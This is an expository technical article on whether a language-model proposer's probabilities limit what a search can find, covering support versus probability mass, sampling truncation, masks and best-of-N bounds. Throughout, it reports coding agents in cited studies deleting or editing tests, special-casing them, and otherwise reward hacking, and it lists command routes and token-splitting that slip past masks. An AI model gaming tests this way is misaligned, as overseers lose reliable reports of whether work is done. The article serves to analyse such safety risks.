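# Support and probability mass: how far a language-model proposer restricts a search

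## Language models as proposers, and two meanings of restricting a search

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Chatbots use one to write replies. Many newer systems use one to search. The model writes several candidate answers, plans or pieces of code, and something else, such as a test or a second model, picks the one to use. The search can only pick from what the language model wrote. This may seem reassuring, since a model that learned from human text, and then from human approval, will presumably write acceptable things.

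How reassuring this is depends on what "can only" means. A language model rules out almost no strings of text, even harmful ones, because the last step of its calculation never produces a probability of exactly zero. But it makes some strings far less likely than others, and any protection has to come from that difference.

### From single tokens to whole outputs

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of around a hundred thousand entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token, and these probabilities add up to one. To generate text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special end marker.

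The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write $c$ for the context, meaning all the text the model has in front of it before it starts, and $y = y_1 \dots y_T$ for an output of $T$ tokens. Then

$$p(y \mid c) = p(y_1 \mid c)\; p(y_2 \mid c, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid c, y_1 \dots y_{T-1})\; p(\text{end} \mid c, y).$$

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) instead starts with a probability distribution over complete strings and derives the factors from it. Each factor is the probability that a string beginning with the text so far continues with a given token. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) also uses this construction. The course text *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a collection of next-token rules does not always define a distribution over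 finite strings. If the end marker becomes improbable fast enough as the text grows, some probability goes to strings that never end. This does not matter here because working systems cap the length of an output.

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a sequence gets longer. A model that gives 90% to one particular token at each of 100 steps will write that exact sequence about once in 38,000 attempts. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even a coin with a 90% chance of heads per toss is very unlikely to produce a long unbroken run of heads. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 tosses, the most likely sequence is all heads, which comes up about 0.08% of the time. Each sequence with 13, 14 or 15 heads is less likely than that, but there are so many that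 together they account for over 53% of the probability. Similarly, almost any long text a language model writes was extremely improbable beforehand as an exact string.

The tiny probability of one particular harmful string therefore doesn't show that harmful output is unlikely. A program that deletes a file can be written with different comments, variable names or command order, and each version is a separate string. The risk depends on the total probability of all these versions.

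### Proposers, evaluators and scaffolds

In a search, the proposer is the language model that generates candidates, and the evaluator is whatever scores or accepts them. The evaluator can be a suite of software tests, a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings), an estimate of how promising a half-finished plan is, or another language model instructed to grade. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, write the evaluator as a function $V(x, y)$ that scores, from 0 to 1, how well output $y$ solves problem $x$. One model can fill both roles under different prompts, so Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, defines the roles separately from the model that fills them.

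Best-of-N is the simplest search. The system independently draws $N$ complete outputs from the proposer and returns the one that the evaluator scores highest.

Tree search builds an output in steps. At each step, the proposer generates several continuations, the evaluator scores the partial results, and the system extends those that score well and drops others. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the cycle as proposing a step, verifying partial progress, branching and pruning.

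AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, describes a scaffold as code built around a language model to augment its capabilities, and notes that the term is fuzzy. In practice, the scaffold selects the text the model gets, runs the commands the model writes, adds the results to the context and determines whether to continue.

### A coding agent and a failing test

The example used throughout is a coding agent, a language model in a scaffold that lets it read and edit files and run commands. Its task is to make a set of failing tests pass. It can find and fix the bug, or it can edit or delete the tests. If the evaluator only checks whether the tests pass, both approaches get full marks.

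Agents do take the second course. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two coding benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification, for example by changing the correct count that a function should return from 2 to 3. They told the agents that the specification took priority over the tests, so an agent could pass only by cheating. On SWE-bench, which uses real software projects with many files, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which a single expected value was wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, it passed 2.9% of the tasks with the same kind of alteration.

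When the tests directly contradicted each other, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by modifying the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or created objects that compared equal to anything.

The percentages come from 2025 models on tasks with no honest way to pass, so they do not carry over to everyday programming or to current models. They also describe whole runs, in which an agent could submit up to ten times and see which tests failed. The behaviour also occurs outside this benchmark. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built an environment in which an agent could easily hardcode the test cases or edit the test files, and observed explicit reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend) by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *The Verification Horizon*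 (2026) lists tampering with the evaluation harness instead of fixing the software among the reward hacks by coding agents.

### The argument and its two readings

The reassuring argument can now go into premises.

1. The search considers only outputs that the proposer generates.
2. Training has made the proposer generate acceptable outputs.
3. Therefore the search cannot find an unacceptable output.

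A similar idea appears in reinforcement learning, where designers train a model to earn reward but penalise it for straying from a familiar "base policy". The usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, becomes large when the new model often does what the base policy almost never did. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) attack the idea that this penalty should keep outcomes very unlikely if they are very unlikely under the base policy. The forum essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* opens with an informal version, in which the builder of a powerful system is unworried because it is only a text predictor, with no wants or plans.

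Premise 1 has support from engineers, who see it as a problem. Xu and colleagues complain that best-of-N and tree search both build candidates by extending the model's own text, which confines exploration to regions where the model puts substantial probability. They propose splicing together pieces of different candidates. Premise 1 is true of ordinary best-of-N, but a search that splices candidates departs from the premise in its plain form, because the spliced result need not have come from any single run of the proposer.

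The trouble lies in premise 2, and two definitions bring it out. The support of the proposer in context $c$ is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero:

$$\operatorname{supp} p(\cdot \mid c) = \{\, y : p(y \mid c) > 0 \,\}.$$

The probability mass of a set of outputs $B$ is the sum of their probabilities:

$$p(B \mid c) = \sum_{y \in B} p(y \mid c).$$

If $B$ contains every output that shows some behaviour, such as altering the tests, then $p(B \mid c)$ is the base rate of that behaviour, meaning the chance that one ordinary sample in context $c$ shows it. This chance is the probability mass on $B$, and the support determines only whether it is zero.

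If premise 2 means that the proposer *cannot* propose an unacceptable output, so that $p(B \mid c) = 0$, then the argument is valid, because no evaluator, however badly designed, can select a candidate that is never proposed. But the premise is false of nearly every language model in its ordinary form, and *ImpossibleBench* refutes it directly for altering tests.

Premise 2 could instead mean that the proposer *rarely* proposes such an output, so that $p(B \mid c)$ is below some small number. This may well be true of a given model and task, and one can measure it, but the conclusion no longer follows. If one sample in a thousand alters the tests, a search that draws ten thousand independent samples will almost certainly include one that does, and the evaluator then determines whether that candidate wins. The argument is persuasive because premise 2 is plausible when it means "rarely", even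 though the conclusion follows only if it means "cannot".

A restriction imposed outside the proposer can justify saying that a search "cannot" reach some outcome. Zhong and colleagues also ran their agents with read-only test files and undid any modification before scoring. The proposer could still write a command to edit a test, but the command had no effect. These measures did not stop code that special-cased the tests.

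### A program that types at random

We learn little about a proposer from its support. Suppose a program called the random typist picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, including an end marker, and stops when it picks the end marker. Its support is the set of all finite strings, which is also the support of a language model that samples from its full probabilities with no limit on length.

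The typist and the language model assign very different probabilities to the same program, so only the language model can fix bugs in practice. Consider a short repair to a program that takes 50 draws, including the end marker. The typist produces it with probability $(1/100{,}000)^{50}$, or $10^{-250}$. A language model that gives each of those tokens a probability of one half produces the same repair with probability $2^{-50}$, about $10^{-15}$, and it spreads much more probability over other repairs that work equally well.

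Anything that follows from support alone must therefore also be true of the typist. The claim that a search can find only what the proposer could produce is true of the typist, which could produce any malicious program ever written, so the claim gives no assurance about either proposer. If both proposers had unlimited samples, the same evaluator and some cap on length, both searches would end at the same place, among the outputs the evaluator scores highest, and the language model's training would make no difference to the result.

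Real models show a milder version of this effect. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared a small reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model solved 96% in one attempt and the original solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both solved all of them, so a list of the puzzles each model can eventually solve would not show the eightfold difference in their single-attempt success rates.

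### Why full support still leaves a restriction

A proposer that gives every candidate some probability can still restrict a search, so the evaluator is not all that matters. A set can be infinite and lie wholly within the support, yet have almost no probability mass. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) illustrates this with whole numbers. If 0 has a probability of one half, 1 a quarter, 2 an eighth and so on, then each of the infinitely many numbers from 100 up is possible, but their combined probability is $(1/2)^{100}$, so in practice nobody who draws from this distribution will ever see one.

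Wu and colleagues describe many correct answers as "effectively invisible" for this reason, and they count a question as accessible to a model only if the model's chance of answering it correctly in one sample exceeds a stated threshold. The threshold has to depend on the number of samples, because an output whose probability is far below $1/n$ will usually not appear in $n$ samples. An output that is effectively ruled out at a hundred samples may therefore appear in a million.

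Probability mass can restrict a search even when the evaluator scores the candidates equally. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested a range of language models on puzzles with several valid solutions. Repeated samples returned one default solution far more often than they would have if all the valid solutions were equally likely. A correctness checker would have passed any of these solutions, so the proposer's probabilities determined which one was returned.

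### Every probability belongs to a context

The probability that a model alters the tests is defined only for a given $c$, which includes the prompt. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the same impossible tasks, all of which told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest also asked it to pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop and report any test that looked wrong. From the loosest prompt to the strictest, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% and o3's from above 85% to 33%, with no change to either model's weights. Similarly, in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, a cue towards a solution that a model rarely produced was usually enough to make the model produce it.

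An agent changes its own context as it works. In Li's notation, the state of an agent that uses tools is the task description followed by every action and tool response so far, and the proposer's next step depends on all of it. A base rate measured from a fresh prompt may therefore be quite different from the rate after nineteen failed attempts. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit repeatedly and see the failures, the average cheating rate on their contradictory SWE-bench tasks rose modestly, from 33% to 38%.

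Unfamiliar contexts raise a deeper difficulty for premise 2. Cohen and colleagues consider a model that learns by imitating trusted people. In a situation unlike any in its data, a good imitator must be unsure what those people would do, so it gives real probability to actions they would never take. In the simplest case, a person never performs some action and the imitator performs it with a tiny probability. The imitator fits its data very well by the usual measure. Yet a system that copies the imitator exactly is infinitely far from the person in KL divergence, because it sometimes does what the person never does. A search over the imitator's outputs can therefore rely only on such actions being rare, even though the person would never take them.

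## Where nonzero probability comes from and where real systems set it to zero

Every string has some chance of coming out of a language model because of the function that computes the token probabilities. Training has no part in this, and a network with random weights has the same property. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the network computes a score $s_v$, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

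$$p(v) = \frac{e^{s_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{s_u/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the operator chooses. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out.

A softmax computes each token's probability $p(v)$ by dividing the exponential of its score by the finite sum of the exponentials of all the tokens' scores. The exponential of a finite number is positive, so $p(v) > 0$ for every token. The probability of a finite string is a product of these positive numbers, so it is positive too. Wu and colleagues state that this holds when the scores are finite, nothing masks the softmax, and the generation rules permit the string.

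*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035. At temperature 0.1, the third token's probability falls to about $10^{-13}$, still above zero. The paper also derives softmax as the distribution that maximises the average score plus a bonus for spreading probability out. This bonus rises infinitely steeply as a token's probability leaves zero, so the best distribution gives every token some probability. Other bonuses, such as the one behind sparsemax, can give low-scoring tokens exactly zero, so full support is a consequence of choosing softmax.

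### How low the probability can go

Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the largest and smallest scores and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The numerator is at least $e^{s_{\min}/\tau}$, and each of the $V$ terms in the denominator is at most $e^{s_{\max}/\tau}$. Dividing one by the other gives a floor:

$$p(v) \ge \frac{e^{-\Delta/\tau}}{V}.$$

With $V = 100{,}000$, a gap of 30 and a temperature of 1, the floor is about $10^{-18}$ per token, since $e^{-30}$ is about $10^{-13}$. For a string of 50 tokens, the floor is about $10^{-901}$, far below the random typist's probability of $10^{-250}$ for any string of that length. Halving the temperature doubles the effective gap and lowers the floor to about $10^{-31}$ per token.

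The floor is not absurdly pessimistic, because the lowest-scoring token's probability also has a small upper bound. The denominator is at least $e^{s_{\max}/\tau}$, so with a gap of 30 that token gets at most $e^{-30}$, or about $10^{-13}$. A string made of the lowest-scoring token at each of 50 steps is in the support, but its probability is between $10^{-901}$ and $10^{-651}$, so nobody will ever sample it.

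### Greedy decoding

Real systems often change the softmax probabilities before they draw a token, and some of these changes set probabilities to exactly zero. The most drastic is greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, so only one output is possible in a given context. Programming interfaces usually offer it as "temperature 0".

In theory, greedy decoding excludes every string but one. But Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still return different outputs at temperature 0. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces such differences to rounding, which varies with the number of requests processed together and the number and version of the graphics processors. A small rounding difference in an early token can change the whole chain of reasoning that follows.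 Each run still produces only one string, but that string can differ between runs, so an operator who has inspected one output may not have seen the one that users get.

Greedy decoding can also exclude a token in every context. The network computes a token's score by multiplying a vector that summarises the context with the token's weight vector. If that weight vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, the token's score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. (Some models add a constant to each score, which complicates the condition.) The token can never rank first, though ordinary sampling can still produce it. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for such tokens. They found them in 13 of the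 translation models and none of the language models, and the tokens were mostly rare and garbled. This effect could not support a safety claim.

### Truncation rules

Truncation sits between greedy decoding and full sampling. At each step a rule selects a set $A$ of tokens to keep, sets the rest to exactly zero and rescales:

$$q(v) = \begin{cases} p(v)/Z & \text{if } v \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad Z = \sum_{u \in A} p(u).$$

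The common rules differ in how they choose $A$. The last two columns below show each rule applied to two invented distributions. In the peaked one, three tokens have probabilities 0.96, 0.02 and 0.01, and thousands of others share the remaining 0.01. In the flat one, 1,000 tokens have probability 0.001 each.

| Rule and setting | Tokens it keeps | Kept, peaked | Kept, flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 40 | The 40 most probable | 40 | 40 |
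| Top-p, 0.95 | The smallest set of top tokens with total probability of at least 0.95 | 1 | 950 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | Those with at least 5% of the top token's probability | 1 | 1,000 |
| Epsilon, 0.0009 | Those with a probability above 0.0009 | 3 | 1,000 |

Repetition loops show the effect of these zeros. A model sometimes repeats a line, giving it a higher probability each time. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) proves that plain sampling leaves some chance of escape at every step. Top-p with a threshold above one half removes that chance exactly when the probability of the loop's next token reaches the threshold. In tests on eleven open models, 71% to 100% of the repeated passages had no exit during the last ten repetitions under top-p 0.9, while every passage had one under plain sampling. Similarly, if a coding agent's model gives 95% probability to a token that begins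 an edit to a test file, top-p 0.9 makes that token certain and removes the 5% chance of doing something else.

Rescaling also raises the probability of the tokens that truncation keeps. Top-p 0.95 can multiply a kept token's probability by up to $1/0.95$, or about 1.05. Over 50 tokens the factor can reach 13, so an unwanted string that can still be generated after truncation may become several times more likely than it was under the model's original probabilities.

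The same settings can produce different supports depending on the order in which they are applied. Temperature alone removes no tokens, but it changes the probabilities that top-p and min-p use. Chen and Wang note that, by default, llama.cpp truncates before applying the temperature and Transformers truncates afterwards. With min-p 0.05 and a temperature of 0.5, truncating first removes tokens with less than 5% of the top token's original probability, while truncating afterwards removes those with less than about 22%. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule based on the shape of the sorted scores instead, so that the kept set stays the same at every temperature.

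A deployed proposer may not truncate at all. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested open models on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Default temperatures cluster between 0.6 and 1.0. At 0.7 and 1.0, no truncation rule improved accuracy on the six models whose accuracy was stable, though the data don't rule out a gain of up to 9 points. At 1.3, truncation did help models whose output otherwise became gibberish. An operator may therefore have little reason to turn truncation on at ordinary temperatures. But Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Truncation Blind Spot* that a sampler's inherited defaults can truncate even when the operator has only set a temperature.

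### Truncation as the removal of smoothing

An argument for truncation is that it should make a proposer safer, because it removes tokens that no sensible writer would use. The argument starts from the training loss. For each token of real text, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Because a model cannot predict every continuation, minimizing this loss leads it to give every token a little probability.

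Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, turned this into an idealised picture. They treated the model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution of text, $p^*$, and a nearly uniform smoothing distribution, $r$:

$$p(v \mid c) = \lambda\, p^*(v \mid c) + (1-\lambda)\, r(v \mid c).$$

On this view, the purpose of truncation is to recover the support of $p^*$. If $\lambda$ is at least 0.8, $r$ is exactly uniform and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, then a token that never follows in real text gets a probability of at most $0.2/100{,}000$, or two in a million. Any token with a higher probability must be a real continuation. Removing the smoothing matters most in long outputs. If smoothing contributed only one token in a thousand, an output of 1,000 tokens would still have a 63% chance of containing at least one such token, and each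 one puts the model in a context unlike those it was trained on. Hewitt and colleagues showed the effect with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. After smoothing, its text turned to nonsense as soon as it drew a word it had never counted after the previous four.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probability threshold can remove every token whose true probability is zero. Suppose the model never underestimates the logarithm of a token's true probability by more than $\delta$. Since probabilities sum to one, it cannot overestimate any token's probability by more than $1 - e^{-\delta}$. A rule that drops every token whose model probability is at or below that threshold therefore drops all those with a true probability of zero, but it can also drop tokens with a nonzero true probability. If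 the model's probability can be 10% too low for some token, the threshold is 0.1, and the rule discards every token to which the model assigns a probability of 10% or less.

Practical rules cut less, but they still exclude many tokens that people write. Garcés Arias and colleagues ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopaedia articles through five open models and measured how often each rule excluded the writer's next token. The share was 18% for top-k with $k = 10$, 8% for $k = 50$, 8% for top-p 0.9 and 4% for top-p 0.95. Rules with a probability floor, such as epsilon, did better than top-p 0.9, but even the best excluded 4% to 5%.

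The larger difficulty for a safety argument is that "true" here refers to the distribution of internet text, which Finlayson and colleagues use as a stand-in for $p^*$. People on the internet write malware and commands that delete test files, so a rule that perfectly recovered the support of human text would keep both. It would remove only the actions that a good imitator takes but the people it imitates never would.

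### Masks and length limits

A mask excludes tokens by rule, whatever their probability. The program sets the forbidden tokens' scores to minus infinity before the softmax, and since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, they get a probability of exactly zero. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in its definition of the scores used for sampling. The most common kind is a grammar mask, which at each step permits only tokens that can continue a well-formed output, such as a valid tool call in JSON format.

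This exclusion is exact, but it concerns the form of the output. Chen and Wang observe that a grammar guarantees well-formed output but doesn't stop a model from repeating a valid record forever. Likewise, a call that edits a test file is as well formed as one that edits the faulty code. A mask can exclude an action if the grammar is small enough for someone to check everything it permits. For example, if the grammar allows only a file-reading tool, the agent cannot write to any file by calling it. That guarantee no longer holds if the grammar also permits a general command line. A filter that judges what a command would do makes errors, so its exclusions are not exact.

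Length limits also set some probabilities to exactly zero. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, no single output can contain 1,001. The program usually cuts off an output that hits the cap instead of redrawing it, so the cap excludes long outputs but adds fragments of them. Two of the models La Rosa tested, OLMo-3 and Qwen3.5, hit a cap of 1,024 tokens on 47% and 29% of multiple-choice questions, respectively, at temperature 0.7. A cap does little to prevent dangerous actions that are short to write, such as deleting a file, and an agent can spread a longer plan over several outputs.

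### The limits of computer arithmetic

The proof that softmax is always positive assumes exact arithmetic. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the smallest positive number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so a token's computed probability is zero if its score is more than about 104 below the top score.

Random-number generation sets probabilities to zero much sooner. Many programs sample with the Gumbel-max trick. For each token, they draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, add the noise $g = -\log(-\log u)$ to the score and pick the token with the highest total. With perfect random numbers, this reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. But the largest 32-bit number below 1 is $1 - 2^{-24}$, so the noise cannot exceed about 16.6, as Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*. In 64-bit arithmetic, the limit is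 about 36.7.

Softmax gives a token whose score is 30 below the top one a probability of up to $10^{-13}$. The 32-bit sampler can select that token only if the top token's noise falls below about $-13.4$, which has a probability below $10^{-270{,}000}$ under ideal noise. This sampler will therefore not produce the token, even though it is in the softmax support.

The loss is gradual. Zheng and colleagues derived a formula for the distorted probabilities and showed that probability shifts from less likely tokens to more likely ones, much as it would at a lower temperature. According to the documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, its default 32-bit sampling is biased for events with a probability below about $10^{-7}$. A slower mode lowers that limit to about $10^{-14}$.

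Zheng and colleagues found no notable problem in models that write one token at a time. The serious distortion arose in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks throughout a text and draw far more random numbers. *GRAFT* (2026) tested another standard 32-bit sampler on an artificial distribution. Over 400,000 draws, unlikely tokens as a group came up 0.993 times as often as they should have, a difference within the margin of error. That is too few draws to check whether a token with a probability of $10^{-12}$ comes up as often as it should.

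The rounding limit applies to each token separately, so a sampler can produce whole strings that are far less likely than any single token it rounds to zero. A string of 50 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has a probability of $10^{-150}$, and a 32-bit sampler can still produce it with that probability. Rounding therefore does little to exclude plans made of many fairly ordinary steps.

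### Many strings, one action

Truncation excludes a very large number of strings. If a rule drops 8% of the tokens that human writers choose, and the losses are independent, a proposer could reproduce only about 1.5% of 50-token human passages word for word. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that the losses need not be independent. The proposer could still express the meaning of the other 98.5% of passages in slightly different words.

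The same is true of actions. The base rate of altering a test is the total probability of $B$, the set of all strings that alter one. Truncation reduces this rate to zero only if every string in $B$ contains at least one token that the rule removes at the point where it occurs.

An agent can get around a failing test in many ways. It can delete the file with `rm`, restore an older version with `git`, change the expected value with `sed`, overwrite the file with a short Python script, or use the editing tool to mark the test as skipped. In the invented figures below, each row gives the probability that the agent's next command begins a certain way and the probability that a command with that beginning alters a test.

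| Start of the command | Probability | Chance that it alters a test | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing tool | 0.600 | 0.005 | 0.0030 |
| Reading a file | 0.249 | 0 | 0 |
| `python` | 0.100 | 0.01 | 0.0010 |
| `sed` | 0.030 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| `git` | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| `rm` | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

The total probability of altering a test is 0.0053. If a rule removes every beginning with a probability below 1%, it removes only `rm`. That is the most suspicious beginning on the list, and half of the commands that start with it alter a test. After rescaling, the probability of altering a test is 0.0048, a reduction of less than a tenth. Most of the risk came from beginnings that also start legitimate commands, and no rule based on the first token's probability can separate the two. Truncation at later tokens might remove more of the routes to altering a test, or it might remove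 harmless alternatives and make the remaining routes likelier.

Banning particular tokens runs into the same problem even sooner. If a mask forbids the token `rm`, the model can usually spell the command with the separate tokens `r` and `m`, and the command runs the same way.

*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how often different strings lead to the same answer. The method treats truncated sampling as a tree that branches wherever more than one token survives, and it explores the branches one by one instead of sampling them. With enough time it would list every string in the truncated support. Many branches soon rejoin the text of an earlier one, so the method abandons a branch once ten consecutive tokens match. More than 85% of the abandoned branches would have ended in the same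 final answer. This figure overstates how similar branches are in general, because the abandoned branches had already converged, but it shows that removing one token often doesn't change the outcome.

The base rate that matters for a search is therefore the one under the temperature and truncation rule in use. Wu and colleagues define a model's chance of success the same way. A search that keeps only the actions the proposer sampled at each step narrows the options further, but it misses an action only if the proposer sampled none of that action's versions.

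## Repeated sampling and best-of-N selection

Let $p$ be the base rate at which the proposer alters the tests. If an agent draws $N$ independent samples from the same context, the chance that none of them alters the tests is $(1-p)^N$. The chance that at least one does is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If a behaviour has probability $p$ per sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^N$, which is close to $1-e^{-pN}$ for small $p$. While $N$ is well below $1/p$, this is about $Np$, so doubling the number of samples roughly doubles the chance. It reaches about 63% at $N = 1/p$, then levels off towards 1. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour takes roughly $3/p$ samples, or about 3,000 for a base rate of one in a thousand.

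### A ceiling that holds for any evaluator

Best-of-N returns only one of its candidates, and it can return a harmful one only if it has drawn one. Writing $B$ for the set of harmful outputs, this gives

$$\Pr(\text{best-of-}N \text{ returns an output in } B) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^N \;\le\; Np.$$

This bound does not depend on the evaluator. If the evaluator always prefers harmful candidates, the probability of returning a harmful output equals the middle expression. If it picks at random, the probability is $p$, the same as without search. If it always ranks harmful candidates last, it returns a harmful output only when all $N$ candidates are harmful, which has probability $p^N$.

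The upper bound $Np$ also holds when the draws are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

For a behaviour with a base rate of one in a million, the numbers are as follows.

| Draws | Chance of at least one harmful candidate | Ceiling $Np$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 100% |

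With a thousand draws, the worst possible evaluator makes the behaviour a thousand times more likely, which is still rare, but after a million draws the proposer's low probability no longer guarantees that the behaviour will be rare. These probabilities are per search, so a company that runs 10,000 best-of-1,000 searches a day on such tasks could expect up to ten harmful results a day.

### How much one output can gain

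The same ceiling applies to each individual output. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the full distribution of what best-of-N returns, assuming that no two outputs get the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that one sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The search returns $y$ when every sample scores at most as high as $y$ but not all of them score lower:

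$$p_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

The difference $F(y) - F^-(y)$ is $p(y)$, the proposer's probability of $y$. In the factorization $a^N - b^N = (a-b)(a^{N-1} + a^{N-2}b + \dots + b^{N-1})$, the second factor has $N$ terms, each at most 1, so $p_N(y) \le N\,p(y)$. The density ratio, which is the whole system's probability of an output divided by the proposer's, is therefore at most $N$.

Few outputs come close to that factor. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works through a case in which each individual output has negligible probability. If an output beats a fraction $u$ of the proposer's samples, best-of-$N$ multiplies its density by $N u^{N-1}$. With $N = 1{,}000$, an output that beats 99.9% of samples becomes 368 times likelier, while one that beats 99% becomes about 23 times less likely, because the 1,000 samples nearly always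 include a better one. Only about the top 0.7% of outputs become likelier, so the search makes a harmful plan likelier only if the evaluator ranks it in that group.

### What the KL bound adds

Papers on best-of-N more often quote a bound on the KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs that the search returns:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_N \,\|\, p) \;\le\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

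Many earlier papers gave this formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a fair coin with an evaluator that prefers heads. As $N$ grows, best-of-N returns heads almost always and the formula increases without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. The formula is accurate when every output is so unlikely that $N$ samples rarely contain the same one twice, which is usual for long texts.

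The bound is 5.9 for a thousand samples and 12.8 for a million. It is a useful measure of how far a search has moved from the proposer overall, and it puts best-of-N on the same scale as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that if best-of-N uses $e^K$ samples for a KL budget of $K$, the two methods become alike per token as outputs get longer. Their proof assumes a simplified model in which each token depends only on recent context and the reward is a sum of local terms. A budget of 0.1 per token over 1,000 tokens would correspond to $e^{100}$ samples, or about $10^{43}$, far more than anyone could draw.

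The KL bound is a much weaker safety guarantee than the ceiling. Suppose a behaviour has a base rate of one in a million. If we know only that a system's KL divergence from the proposer is at most 5.9, the system could show the behaviour 48% of the time. Best-of-1,000 has the same KL bound but shows the behaviour at most 0.1% of the time, because no density ratio can exceed 1,000. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the density ratios, so it can stay small even when a few ratios are enormous. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the Rényi divergences for best-of-N, a family that gives large ratios more weight as a parameter rises. The bound runs from the KL formula at one end of the family to $\log N$, the logarithm of the ceiling, at the other.

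### What repeated sampling finds in practice

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. Researchers draw $n$ samples per problem, count the $c$ that pass, and calculate the chance that a random $k$ of the $n$ include a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of } \left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

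In the best-known demonstration of repeated sampling, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues used models that are now old and weak. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem in mathematics and programming, and up to 250 full agent runs per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs.

| Model | Task | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
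| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |

The Pythia result is the most striking because the model has only 160 million parameters. But the check on MATH covers only the final answer, and with 10,000 attempts some correct answers may be lucky guesses. The software results don't have quite this problem, because a patch has to pass the project's tests.

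None of the eight Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues also point out that any model that gives every sequence some probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples. These claims are compatible because a model with a one in 100,000 chance of solving a problem will fail all 10,000 attempts about 90% of the time. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the same point about pass@k in general, saying that unobserved successes "may be rare rather than impossible".

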